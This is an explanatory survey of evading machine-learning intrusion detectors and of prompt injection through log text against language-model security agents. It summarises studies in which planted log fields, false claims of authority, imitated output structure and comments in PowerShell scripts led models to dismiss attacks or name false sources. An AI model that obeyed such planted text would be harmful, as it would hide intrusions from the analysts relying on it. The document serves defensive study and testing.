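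Even the best version did not transfer well. On the Canadian network, XGBoost detected 87% of attacks but flagged 27% of harmless flows. RoBERTa detected the same share of attacks but flagged 78% of harmless flows, which would make it useless in practice. When Atif and Ali trained the models on the Canadian network and tested them on the Australian one, both missed at least 96% of attacks. They suggest that the Canadian attacks were mostly floods and password guessing, so the detectors learned to associate attacks with high volume, but they did not test this explanation.

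Atif and Ali fell into one of the pitfalls themselves. They chose the final features by XGBoost's score on the Canadian network, then used the same network to compare XGBoost with RoBERTa. This makes the 0.812 figure optimistic and the comparison unfair to RoBERTa, but it does not affect the finding that scores on a single network can hide a complete failure.

Their test sets were also half attacks, as they acknowledge. With that mix, over 99% of XGBoost's alerts on its home network were real. On a network where one event in 10,000 is malicious, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be real at the same false-positive rate of 0.57%.

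Poor transfer supports the view that intruders often need no evasion technique, because an attack that looks unfamiliar may be enough. The same weakness appears within a single network. Atif and Ali cite an experiment by Bui, Boffa and colleagues (2024) in which a language model's accuracy fell from 98% to 79% when the test contained new kinds of attack. The sceptics can instead conclude from such results that evasion rates measured on one old dataset are weak evidence about any detector in use.

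### Evasion without gradients or feedback

Atif and Ali's other experiment tested an attack much simpler than the gradient methods. It moves the features of a malicious flow part of the way towards the average harmless flow:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ

Here x is the list of the attack's features, μ is the average of the harmless flows, and ε is the fraction of the distance from x to μ that the attack is moved. If an attack sends 1,000 packets and the average harmless flow has 100, an ε of 0.2 reduces the attack to 820. An attacker can do this calculation without access to the detector. It requires only a rough idea of normal traffic, which an intruder inside the network might well have.

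At an ε of 0.2, XGBoost detected 45% of attacks, down from 99.9%. RoBERTa was much more robust, with F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.99 at every ε tested up to 0.7. Its false-positive rate stayed below 1%, so it did not achieve those scores by classifying everything as an attack. XGBoost may have been more vulnerable because its decision trees compare each feature with fixed thresholds, and a modest shift can move an attack across several of them at once.

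Larger changes did not always help the attacker. XGBoost's F1 score was 0.62 at an ε of 0.2, rose to 0.82 at 0.4 and fell to 0.66 at 0.7. An intruder without feedback could not tell that the smaller change worked better than the medium one. This fits the sceptics' view that blind changes are unreliable, although even at 0.4 the detector missed far more attacks than before the changes.

The experiment changed feature values in ways that real traffic might not be able to match. Atif and Ali ruled out negative sizes and fractions of a packet, but they changed 23 features together, which might not be possible in a working flood or break-in. They also trained RoBERTa only once for each dataset, so its results could differ in another run. RoBERTa was robust but much slower than XGBoost, which processed about 5,800 times as many flows per second. A busy network would probably need a faster detector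 in front of RoBERTa, and that detector would be open to the same attack.

### Choosing features that are hard to change

If attackers can change only some features, a defender can build the detector from the others. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, proposed a score between 0 and 1 for how easily an attacker could change a feature while keeping the traffic valid and the attack effective. It is the geometric mean of five numbers:

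PS = (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅)^(1/5)

- P₁ is 0 for features that the connection depends on, such as the destination address or the protocol, and otherwise 1.
- P₂ rises from 0.5 for a feature with two possible values to 1 for one with 255 or more.
- P₃ is 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2^c, where c is the number of other features that correlate strongly with this one.
- P₄ is 0 if the feature depends only on the server's replies or on other connections, 0.5 if the attacker can influence it only through several other features, and otherwise 1.
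- P₅ is 0.5 if changing the feature means changing the whole flow, as with an average, and otherwise 1.

The score is zero if any of the five numbers is zero. If the longest gap between packets from the client correlates with two other features, its P₃ is 0.625 and its other four numbers are 1, so it scores 0.91. elShehaby and Matrawy class features scoring 0.87 or more as easy to change. The average gap, with the same correlations, scores 0.79 and falls in the middle class. In the 2018 dataset, 31 of 88 features were easy to change and 38 scored zero.

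Discarding the rest barely affected detection on ordinary traffic. With only the zero-scoring features, a neural network's F1 score on the 2015 dataset fell from 0.956 to 0.954. For detectors already in use, the defender can instead replace the changeable features with their average values, without retraining. This sometimes reduced detection more, and a random forest on the 2018 dataset went from catching every attack to missing about 5%. elShehaby and Matrawy report that both methods made the detectors significantly less vulnerable to evasion.

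The method does not depend on how the attacker searches, so it should also work against someone who only guesses. But it assumes the defender has correctly judged what an attacker can change. An intruder who controls the server at the other end can choose its location and its replies, both of which the method treats as hard to change. The small loss of accuracy may also partly reflect the datasets. A detector that relies more on where traffic goes than on how it behaves could be learning which machines the dataset's creators used for their attacks.

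### Adversarial training and simpler models

Adversarial training is the best-known defence, but the evidence for it on network traffic is mixed. Han and colleagues found that it helped less than removing weak features. In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy reported in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* that a small neural network with no defence did better than large ones with adversarial training. They tested about 2,200 configurations, varying the number of layers, the number of features and the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input.

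The best design had one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU activation. When the attacker could shift every feature by half a standard deviation, fewer than 30% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with more than half against deeper, adversarially trained ReLU networks that used all 123 features. The small network trained in 8 seconds, while the deeper ones took 26 and 37 seconds even without adversarial training. Its F1 score on ordinary traffic was 0.995, slightly below the deeper networks' scores.

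The comparison changes several things at once. The researchers did not give the small network adversarial training, so the results don't show whether the two methods would work better together. The limit on the attacker's changes also applied to each feature separately, so the attacker could make about four times as much total change with 123 features as with 30. At some settings, though, networks with only 12 features were easier to fool than those with 30, perhaps because each remaining feature mattered more.

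ReLU's apparent advantage may be partly false. ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, and its slope there is also zero, so the gradient gives the attacker less information. elShehaby and Matrawy describe this as gradient masking and count it as a strength. But a low success rate for standard gradient attacks can mean that the attacks missed weaknesses that are still there. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences for image models, all accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven with techniques designed for hidden or misleading gradients. An attacker might also work on a substitute model with a smoother activation function, or not use gradients. The small network still adds no overhead, which is a good reason to use it even if it turns out less robust than these tests suggest.

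### Combining detectors

An ensemble combines several detectors so that an attack has to evade more than one. If an altered attack had a 30% chance of evading each of three detectors, and the chances were independent, it would evade all three less than 3% of the time. The chances are unlikely to be independent, because detectors with similar training data and features tend to share weaknesses. Goyal and colleagues' disguises for host activity transferred poorly between detectors, but one combination still evaded three detectors at once. Detectors that use different evidence, such as network flows and host activity, should share fewer weaknesses.

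The drawback of using three detectors is more false alarms. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events, and an alert from any one of them goes to an analyst. On the network with a million events a day, false alerts could rise from about 1,000 a day to nearly 3,000. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alerts, but an attacker would then need to fool only two detectors rather than all three.

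## Why early designs of security agents left the attacker out, 2023 to 2026

Adding detectors makes evasion harder but produces more alerts, and many SOCs already had more than they could review. Language models seemed able to do much of this review, and since 2023 researchers and vendors have built systems that read alerts, search logs for more evidence and decide what happened. Their designers usually considered attackers who hide from the detector, but few considered attackers who write text for the language model to read.

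### What language models promised

In *OCR-APT*, Aly, Mansour and Youssef (2025) gave the language model a limited role. A graph neural network finds suspicious groups of programs, files and network connections in a computer's audit logs, and the language model turns them into a written account of the attack. In *ProvAgent*, Yan, An and colleagues (2026) objected that this makes the model a mere adviser inside a fixed workflow, and wanted language models to work as analysts with "actual investigative authority". Their system, which cost as little as $0.06 a day to run, uses a conventional detector to screen the logs and a team of agents to form hypotheses about each alert, look for evidence and reconstruct the attack.

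Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, measured how much it helps to let a model search for evidence. In their workflow, one call to the model plans the investigation by choosing from a set of prepared database queries and writing a keyword search. Ordinary software runs the searches, and a second call summarises the results. A third call classifies the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain, or triggers one more round.

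The experiment used two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server, one recorded during an attack that included password guessing and one from a quiet period. The researchers made up the alert, which read only "Suspicious behaviour". Four models each investigated both sets 100 times. When given just the alert and a brief overview of the logs, the models never recognised the attack. With the full workflow, they recognised it in 81% to 100% of runs and called the quiet period malicious in only 2 of 400. However, GPT-5-mini, the model that recognised the attack in every run, also rated the quiet period "uncertain" every time, so it would not have saved analysts from checking any false alarms.

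Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, ran a larger test with 1,247 alerts, which they produced by replaying recorded logs through a working SIEM. They tried five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, and each missed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts. They then built AIDA, in which one model proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third rules on the dispute. AIDA missed 3% of the attack alerts, took about 13 seconds per alert and cost $0.11 per alert. At that rate, the 1,099 daily alerts in the earlier worked example would take about four hours and cost $120, compared with 183 hours of a person's time.

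Companies did not wait for such results. Eilertsen and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Splunk, a maker of SIEM software, in which 65% of security chiefs said they were training their teams to write prompts. Several vendors were already selling security agents that year.

### What the designers assumed about attackers

Yan and colleagues assume a capable attacker who exploits unknown flaws, uses tools already on the machine and imitates normal behaviour. "Following prior work", they also trust the operating system's kernel and its audit software, and assume that nobody can tamper with the logs after collection. They conclude from this that the data is trustworthy throughout their pipeline, including the agents. Their attacker tries to look normal to the detector but does not try to influence the agents, for example through a file name.

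Aly and colleagues make the same assumption about audit logs and leave data poisoning out of scope. Their detector ignores file paths and network addresses, partly because attackers can easily change them. But the system keeps those details for the investigation stage, where a language model reads them as text to pick out signs of compromise and write the report.

Eilertsen and colleagues mention prompt injection in a short item at the end of their list of future work, saying that it "needs to be addressed". Their workflow's safeguards protect the database from the model. Software checks each query the model writes, allows only reads and returns at most five rows. The workflow has no equivalent check on log text before it reaches the model. The call that gives the verdict also receives only the summary, so if log text has distorted the summary, the call has no original records to check it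 against.

Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that AIDA may make wrong decisions when someone has influenced the evidence. AIDA's Adversary component is the model that challenges a proposed decision, not a simulated attacker.

NLLog, the log classifier described earlier, comes closer to including the attacker, because Ndichu and colleagues trust the logging software but not every value in the logs. NLLog also replaces addresses, ports and identifiers with placeholders, so some of what an attacker writes never reaches the model. The researchers did this to make logs easier to process, and any protection is a side effect. They exclude attacks that can be recognised only from the order of individually harmless events or by linking several sessions or machines, and they recommend running other detectors alongside NLLog to cover these.

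### How common the omission was

In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) compared their own system with six earlier ones on whether each treats telemetry as untrusted. They marked all six "No" and their own "Identified, not yet mitigated".

The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the six systems do such different jobs. One is a set of decoy machines with no agent, another reads published threat reports rather than logs, and a third plays through a scripted exercise. LogPrécis, from 2024, does read logs, but its model only labels the attack tactics in them, so hostile text could do little more than cause a wrong label. The missing precaution clearly matters for the other two, an agent that responds to network incidents and a framework Alharthi co-wrote for investigating cloud logs. The six are also not a representative sample, since they were chosen for comparison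 in a paper presenting a seventh system.

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader count, based on 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026. The papers cover both offensive and defensive agents, and one paper can appear in several rows.

| Design feature or test | Papers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous workflow | 95 |
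| Layer that enforces rules on the agent | 13 |
| Person supervises and can step in | 8 |
| Person takes part in the workflow, for example by approving actions | 5 |
| Test of resistance to prompt injection | 6 |
| Test of whether the agent stays within its authorised scope | 5 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that the field has built agents that can act but has not yet limited their authority or made their behaviour auditable. The gap also appears in the papers they list on SOC tasks. They assign 22 papers to log and traffic analysis and 17 to automated incident response, with some overlap, and none of these is among the six that tested resistance to prompt injection. Two of the 22 dealt with poisoned data, one of them only as a conceptual design.

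These counts include only what researchers tested, so they leave out designers who thought about prompt injection but did not measure it. Seven of the 17 incident-response papers used simulated networks, where the agent may have had no text from outsiders to read. Even so, if designers had regularly treated logs as hostile input, at least a few of the 22 papers on log and traffic analysis would probably have included a test.

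### Designs that included the attacker

Only two of the six papers that tested for prompt injection describe defensive tools. The other four describe benchmarks, attack tools or ways of finding flaws in agents.

The defensive tool ZT-ICAS scans software for vulnerabilities. Its designers assumed that an attacker might plant misleading text in code comments or in the descriptions of the components a program uses. According to Nie and colleagues, the system neutralises such text before the model reads it and limits what the agent's tools can do. The designers tested it on manipulated code and also checked that it remained useful, since an agent that refuses to do anything would pass a test of security alone. They reported that the slowdown was manageable.

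PhishAgent, the other defensive tool, examines web pages for signs of phishing. Anyone building such a detector expects deceptive pages, because phishing is meant to deceive. Much the same applies to code from strangers. But a log sits on the defender's own server and comes from software the defender installed, so designers may have found it easier to forget that outsiders supply part of the text. This explanation is a guess, but it fits where the two defensive tests occurred.

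Manivannan and Alharthi's system belongs partly in this group. It watches a decoy storage area that no legitimate user has reason to open, and when somebody does, an agent investigates and writes a report. They point out that a decoy makes prompt injection easier, because it is meant for attackers to touch, and if it accepts uploads, an attacker can choose file names expecting a defender to read them. The system groups related events using only fields that the cloud provider generates, so names chosen by an attacker cannot confuse that step, but they still reach the model that writes the report. The system completely reconstructed nine of the ten intrusion scenarios the researchers ran, but they did not test it against prompt injection.

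### Unaltered logs and trustworthy content

Designers often justified trusting logs by pointing out that earlier researchers had trusted them. Yan and colleagues cite Flash and Kairos, two detectors based on graph neural networks, and Aly and colleagues cite five earlier works.

The older detection research assumed log integrity for a sensible reason. An intruder who controls the operating system's kernel can stop it from recording anything, and no detector that depends on those records can work without them.

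The assumption does not cover text that an attacker chose. In a cloud storage log, for example, the provider determines the time, credential and source address, while the client chooses the requested file name and the user agent. Manivannan and Alharthi suggest separating the two kinds of field, which they call provider-derived and client-supplied, before anything reaches a model.

Confusing the integrity of logs with their trustworthiness did limited harm when conventional detectors processed them. An attacker could use a misleading file name to evade a graph neural network if the name changed the numbers the network computes. Goyal and colleagues also showed that an intruder can hide among accurate records of harmless activity. But the network cannot follow an instruction in a file name. Designers kept the old assumption when they gave the same logs to a language model, which might treat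 some of the text as instructions. Yan and colleagues, for example, call the data "trustworthy" for the whole pipeline, which extends an assumption about storage to the language model without justification.

The designers worried about unreliable output, mainly hallucination, where a model invents facts. Yan and colleagues have several agents check one another's evidence. Eilertsen and colleagues instruct the model never to invent data. AIDA keeps all retrieved evidence in a ledger that its agents can add to but not edit. Manivannan and Alharthi give the report-writing model only fields that the agent actually observed, so it has no blank fields to fill with guesses.

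These measures tie the model's conclusions to the evidence, which helps only if the evidence is sound. Cognitive SOC, one of the systems Nie and colleagues review, linked 99.6% of its claims to a source and had a hallucination rate of 0.1% on 1,000 alerts. Neither figure measures whether an outsider wrote the evidence. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that a planted falsehood could even seem more credible in a report whose other statements are well supported.

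### Other reasons, stated and inferred

Besides the precedent of older research, the designers give two reasons that bear on why they left the attacker out. Eilertsen and colleagues describe their workflow as a proof of concept, and Tsegai and colleagues rely on human review as a safeguard. Benchmarks, datasets and the volume of alerts may also have led designers to ignore attackers, but none of them says so, and these three reasons are inferred from how they built and tested their systems.

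**Proof of concept.** Eilertsen and colleagues say they tested one attack scenario with an imagined alert and that their workflow is not ready for production. These limits are a good reason for a single paper to postpone work on prompt injection, but a weaker explanation for why a whole field did so, because new prototypes kept appearing for three years and each team could leave the problem to the next.

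Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as a tool to support analysts and recommend that people review decisions with serious consequences. But in their test, AIDA passed only 18.4% of alerts to analysts and closed the rest, and they note that a closed alert may receive no further review. Analysts would therefore see most of AIDA's false alarms but few of the attacks it dismissed. In the test, 7 of the roughly 1,000 closed alerts were attacks, even though nobody was trying to influence the model. An attacker who did try would want more attacks closed, and human review as described would rarely catch them. A person who reads the model's report instead of the logs also doesn't check its decision independently.

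**Benchmarks reward accuracy.** Of the 100 papers in Nie and colleagues' review, 51 measured how often the agent completed its task and 34 used precision, recall or F1. Researchers compete on these scores, and handling hostile text doesn't raise them when the test contains no such text.

AIDA's results show that a high score may reveal little about attackers. The test included 225 attack alerts, of which 220 came from just two detection rules that react to failed web requests. Neither rule produced any harmless alerts. Someone who knew this could have escalated every alert from those two rules, dismissed everything else and achieved an F1 score of 0.989 without a language model. AIDA scored 0.958. This comparison relies on hindsight, and AIDA also did well on a second set of alerts, with an F1 score of 0.927, although only 20 of those 337 alerts were attacks. Still, the main score largely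 measures whether a system recognises noisy scanning of a website, and is almost no guide to how it would handle an intruder who knows that a model will read the logs.

Researchers tested several early security agents on datasets without an adaptive attacker. Aly and colleagues and Yan and colleagues used recordings from exercises run by DARPA, an American defence research agency. Eilertsen, Ndichu, Tsegai and their respective colleagues used data from the AIT family of simulated attacks on company networks. The attackers in these datasets had no reason to write anything for a language model. Forrest and colleagues' 1996 tests also lacked an adaptive attacker.

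Tsegai and colleagues let the agent choose what to search for in replayed logs, which is more realistic than giving it a fixed file, but the recorded attacker cannot respond to what the agent does. To test an agent against an adaptive attacker, researchers need to write new log entries or run a live exercise, and both take more work than downloading a public dataset. Eilertsen and colleagues describe the shortage of realistic security data as a general difficulty, but they do not give it as a reason for leaving out prompt injection.

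Yan et al. and Eilertsen et al. both begin with alert fatigue to explain why SOCs need automation. Alert fatigue may also have made prompt injection look like a minor concern, because a SOC that cannot read most of its alerts could gain even from a tool that sorts them correctly only most of the time. But a large volume of alerts also increases the damage from a misled model, because busy staff are less likely to catch its mistakes.

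### Whether protection can wait

There is a reasonable case for leaving prompt injection until later, since no security study can cover every attacker. Sommer and Paxson argued in 2010 that researchers should make anomaly detectors useful before worrying much about sophisticated evasion. The same argument applies to the first security agents. The five approaches that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed at least 40% of attack alerts even when nobody was trying to mislead them. No SOC should have relied on such a system, so protecting it from hostile text would have been a poor use of time. Early work on performance also showed which designs were worth protecting.

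Some protections are much easier to include from the start than to add later. Manivannan and Alharthi could keep attackers' text out of the step that groups events because they chose the fields for that step. To complete the protection, they would need to shorten and clean the client's text when it arrives, keep the raw text out of all later matching and scoring, mark it as data in the prompt, and clean it again in the finished report. Those changes affect nearly every stage of the system. In a design like ProvAgent, where agents decide what to look up, the protection would also have to cover every search result. None of these papers measures how much work it takes to add protection later, so the claim that it is much harder is an inference from how the systems are built.

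The risk also grows once an agent can act. Manivannan and Alharthi note that their system's output could trigger automatic responses, such as revoking a credential or blocking an address. A successful injection would then make the system act against the wrong target, rather than just produce a misleading report. They did not build this feature, and they say any such system must be protected against injection before it is used in production.

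Nie and colleagues propose deciding how long protection can wait by matching an agent's freedom to the harm it could do. An agent that summarises old records might run without supervision, one that triages vulnerabilities would have a person watching, and one that takes containment actions would need approval. This is sensible, but a task's apparent risk can be misleading. For example, closing an alert looks harmless but may end the only investigation an intrusion would have received.

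Researchers can therefore most easily justify postponing work on attacks when they are building prototypes that nobody relies on. The delay was already harder to justify for the field as a whole in 2025, when vendors were selling security agents and researchers still listed prompt injection as future work.

### How Microsoft and Google answered reports

Researchers who found that text in logs could mislead language models began reporting the problem to large vendors. Two replies are public, both disclosed by the researchers who received them.

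A consultant at LevelBlue, which monitors security for other organisations, found that the Windows log of failed logins accepts at least 120 characters in the user name field, although documentation gave a limit of 20, and another 120 in the domain field. Anyone who can attempt a login can fill in both fields, which leaves plenty of room for a message to a model that summarises the log. The consultant reported this to Microsoft, whose security team replied that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

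Microsoft's decision is easier to understand because LevelBlue's demonstration used an unnamed model with a short set of instructions, and the report does not identify any Microsoft security product that was misled. Windows had recorded what the client typed, as a log should. Shortening the fields might make an attack harder, but it could also remove evidence.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) describes reporting to Google that Model Armor, its filter for detecting prompt injection, had missed every malicious instruction Shah placed in realistic cloud logs. Google replied that bypasses of safety guardrails are "not in scope, regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". The reply came from Google's vulnerability reward programme, so it rules out a reward for such reports but does not show that Google will leave the filter unchanged. Shah also reported failures in a similar Microsoft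 filter but does not mention a reply.

Google's position differs from that of BlackBerry Cylance, which in 2019 treated the bypass of its malware classifier as a fault and updated the product. One difference is that Cylance could remove the features the attack exploited. A filter for ordinary language has no short list of features to remove, so a company that paid for every wording that got past it might have to keep paying indefinitely.

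Responsibility is also harder to assign. When Apache's web server failed to filter control characters from its logs, the flaw was in one program, and its developers could fix it. When a model follows an instruction in a login record, the operating system has logged the login correctly, the SIEM has delivered the record unchanged, and the model has responded to text in its prompt. Each supplier can reasonably say that its part worked as intended. The SOC that connected the parts may therefore be the only party able to test them together, and it can't count on a patch or a public warning to prompt it to do so.

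## Text in logs that changes a model's conclusions, 2025 to 2026

The LevelBlue consultant who wrote to Microsoft needed only a failed login to get text into a language model's input. Other researchers have measured how often such text changes a model's conclusions, and their results range from never to every time.

### How a log entry reaches the model

A model that reads logs receives them in the same text as the defender's instructions and cannot reliably tell the two apart. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, from the software company JFrog, describes the same weakness in models that scan files and compares it to SQL injection, in which a database treats an outsider's text as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Current language models have no equivalent, and an outsider can imitate the labels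 that mark log entries as data.

Text written by outsiders is often the evidence of an attack, so the model can't skip it. For example, someone attacking a database through a website may put database commands in the URL, and a model that ignored the URL would miss the attack.

Planted text can be an instruction or a false statement, such as a claim that the activity is part of an approved test. A model doing triage has to look for explanations like this because benign triggers have them, so it may accept a forged one.

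An attacker who uses log text to change a model's conclusions may keep the SOC from investigating a serious incident without stealing a password or changing a database. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) therefore propose that security testers also count an attack as successful when it makes an AI system fail at its purpose, provided that the testers specify what the attacker can do and show a feasible route.

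### How logs differ from web pages

Most research on indirect prompt injection has dealt with web pages and documents. An attacker who plants text in a web page usually has to trick somebody into having a model read it. With logs, the defender's own software collects the text and stores it until a model reads it, and the model is more likely to examine suspicious activity than ordinary activity. One request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it. A SOC also can't skip records of suspicious traffic the way a cautious person can avoid a suspicious website.

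Planting text in logs also has disadvantages for the attacker. As with an IDS, the defender receives the verdict, so an outsider rarely learns whether the text worked. The text also stays in the defender's records, whereas someone who plants text on their own website can delete it afterwards.

### Public demonstrations

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three demonstrations by its SpiderLabs team. Each gave a different, unnamed model a short set of instructions and a single log entry, which recorded a web request, a failed login over SSH (a common method of remote access) or a failed Windows login. In all three, text supplied by the client made the model report a false source address.

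In the Windows case, the summary also named the wrong workstation, so the failed login seemed to come from a payroll computer. The model then recommended investigating the false address. An analyst who followed that advice would have wasted time on an uninvolved machine while the attack continued. The original log still contained the correct details, but the summary gave analysts no reason to check them. LevelBlue shows only one response to each planted text, so its examples show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

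Sygnia, an incident-response company, demonstrated a version for an attacker who can already run commands on a machine. According to *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026), Sygnia reported that comments in a script written in PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows, had manipulated the AI summaries shown to SOC staff. The comments were meant to make the summaries leave out obvious signs of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords. An attacker can add comments without changing what a script does, because PowerShell ignores them when the script runs.

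*The Trifecta* (2025), by the security company Tenable, reports a test of Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google tool already on the market that explains and summarises customers' cloud logs. The researchers sent a request containing planted text to a cloud service they had set up as a mock victim, then asked the assistant to explain the resulting log entry. Its answer included their message and a link to a phishing page. The planted text was easy to overlook because the interface hid most of the prompt until the user expanded it. A customer could also have triggered the attack by asking an ordinary question, such as why an app was failing for some users.

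Google responded by removing clickable links from log summaries. This makes phishing harder, but a summary can mislead an analyst without a link. In the abstract of Tenable's 2025 talk *Read Between The Logs*, the researcher wrote that Microsoft's Azure Copilot did not yet seem "mature enough to be susceptible". This suggests that Azure Copilot lacked the relevant features, not that Microsoft had secured them.

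### An experiment with 48 conditions

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) provides the most detailed figures. The paper assumes an attacker who has no account and can only send traffic to the defender's public services. The attacker knows that some language model will read the logs, but not what instructions it has received.

The researchers tested gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024, on classifying log entries, summarising them and recommending a response. They combined these three tasks with four kinds of planted text and four levels of protection, giving 48 conditions. Each condition used 200 artificial log entries, 120 of them malicious, and every malicious entry had planted text in one field that an outsider could control.

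The first kind of text was a direct command to ignore earlier instructions. The second falsely claimed to come from someone with authority in the SOC. The third imitated the structure of trusted output to make it look as if the log had ended and a verdict had begun. The fourth was a command disguised as encoded data. The table shows how often each kind worked when no protection was in place.

| Planted text | Classification | Summary | Advice |
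|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt command | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitated structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Command disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Blunt commands never changed a classification at any level of protection. Pandey and Bhujang think this is because developers have trained models to resist such a well-known trick. The command may also have looked like further evidence of an attack. Pandey and Bhujang did not report results for malicious entries without planted text. This is partly offset by the fact that the model never classified an attack as harmless when the planted text was ineffective, so it could evidently recognise the attacks.

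False claims of authority caused the unprotected classifier to miss 82 of the 120 malicious entries (68%, with a margin of error of up to nine percentage points). Pandey and Bhujang argue that the model still detected the signs of an attack but gave them less weight because of the claim. This fits how triage works, since a genuine note from a colleague saying the activity was approved would be a good reason to dismiss an alert.

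Summarising was the weakest task, probably because the model has more freedom to decide what matters, what to leave out and how to express doubt. The 96% figure covers any summary in which the model accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack, played it down or wrongly concluded that no action was needed. By the researchers' count, none of these summaries explicitly labelled the entry harmless, so software that checked only for such a label would have missed them all.

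That count is a little puzzling, because the one summary they quote from this group includes the words "has been classified as benign", which looks like an explicit label. Perhaps they counted labels only in a fixed format. It is also harder to judge consistently whether a summary understates an attack than whether a classification is wrong. The 96% figure is therefore less certain than the 68%, although the gap between them is large.

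The model gave unsafe advice less often, but when it did, it recommended no action or discouraged escalation in response to a real attack. Across all tasks and texts, the attacks' average success rate was 26.6% without protection and 11.8% with the strongest protection tested.

The share of intrusions hidden can differ from the 68% of malicious entries hidden. If an intrusion produced five alerts, each containing planted text, and the model classified them separately, it would dismiss all five about 15% of the time, assuming the results were independent. They probably aren't, because a model that accepts a claim once may well accept it again. The intrusion may also cause alerts whose fields have no room for planted text, which would make it harder to hide. The attacker has a better chance when the model summarizes the whole incident at once, because one planted entry might change its account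 of all the others.

### Why other tests give different rates

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report a much higher success rate. Their benchmark, LogInject, contains 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 include planted text. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three production models, and up to 88.2%. Attacks that split the text across several entries, which can get past filters that check each entry separately, still succeeded 76.4% of the time.

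Some of the difference comes from what each average includes. Pandey and Bhujang's 26.6% includes two kinds of text that almost never worked, and would be about 50% without them. LogInject's average covers four aims: hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the model's output. It therefore doesn't show how often a model overlooked an attack, which is what the classification test measured.

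A third study, Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, found a much lower overall success rate. It tested five small open models, which organisations can run on their own computers. Before the model wrote its summary, a search selected the log entries most relevant to the analyst's question, as in many real systems. The attacker planted text to make the model write a summary instructing staff to report the problem to an address the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%), but the rate depended heavily on the number of log entries.

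| Log entries | One planted entry | Several planted entries | One disguised as a relevant security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (search did not select it) |
| 100 | 0% (search did not select it) | 1.2% | 0% |

In two of these conditions, the text failed because it never reached the model. In three others with 50 or 100 entries, the text reached the model every time but succeeded in at most 1.2% of runs. The surrounding entries seem to have drawn the model's attention away from it. Repeating the text in the smallest batch made the attack less effective, perhaps because the model treated the repetition as noise.

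A SOC shouldn't rely on this dilution. An analyst investigating an incident narrows the search to a few relevant records, and an automated triage system may see only one alert and the records linked to it. Small organisations and quiet periods also produce small batches. Pandey and Bhujang had their model process each log entry separately, which probably helped the attack.

The two studies also define success differently, so the 96% and 60.4% figures do not measure the same thing. Pandey and Bhujang would count a summary that left out the attack as a success, while the Emerging Evaluations Project, which looked for the attacker's address, would count it as a failure.

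The success rate also depends on the model. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's test, the average ranged from 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini to 26.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A model may score low because it is bad at following instructions in general, including planted ones. Shah found a wider range among models acting as agents that could run commands. The same set of texts made Llama 3.3 70B carry out the planted command 86.2% of the time, but never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

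The wording of an analyst's request can greatly affect whether planted text misleads an agent. Nakajima tested text meant to hide evidence from an agent that investigates computers, using four versions of the request and 50 trials of each. The attack never worked on Qwen3-235B when the request listed detailed steps and specified a fixed answer format, but it worked in at least 98% of trials with each of the three looser requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash was harder to mislead, with attack success rates between 0% and 34%. The detailed request differed from the others in several ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the fixed format.

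### What the tests leave unknown

Pandey and Bhujang generated their logs with a program, following the format of two public datasets. Real logs contain fields that software has shortened, rearranged or combined, and these changes could help or hinder an attacker. For example, a real SIEM might cut off the second half of a text that works when a researcher pastes it into a prompt. Also, 60% of the entries were malicious, which is unrealistic.

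In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster from the software company Salesforce at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Seymour traced which attacker-controlled fields reach a production SIEM, then tested whether text planted in each field reached the agents that use the SIEM and changed their behaviour. Only this study tested a real pipeline, but its public abstract gives no figures.

Another weakness is the age of the models. By December 2026, gpt-4o-mini was more than two years old, and Pandey and Bhujang's own work shows how quickly such results can go out of date. Their simple simulator, based on earlier research, predicted that blunt commands would fool an unprotected classifier 92% of the time, but the measured rate was zero. Their measurements may be just as poor a guide to newer models.

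Newer models may well be harder to mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted all of Shah's texts, is newer than Llama 3.3, although the two also come from different companies and differ in many other ways. But most of these experiments used a fixed set of texts, which is easier to resist than text that an attacker adapts to the model.

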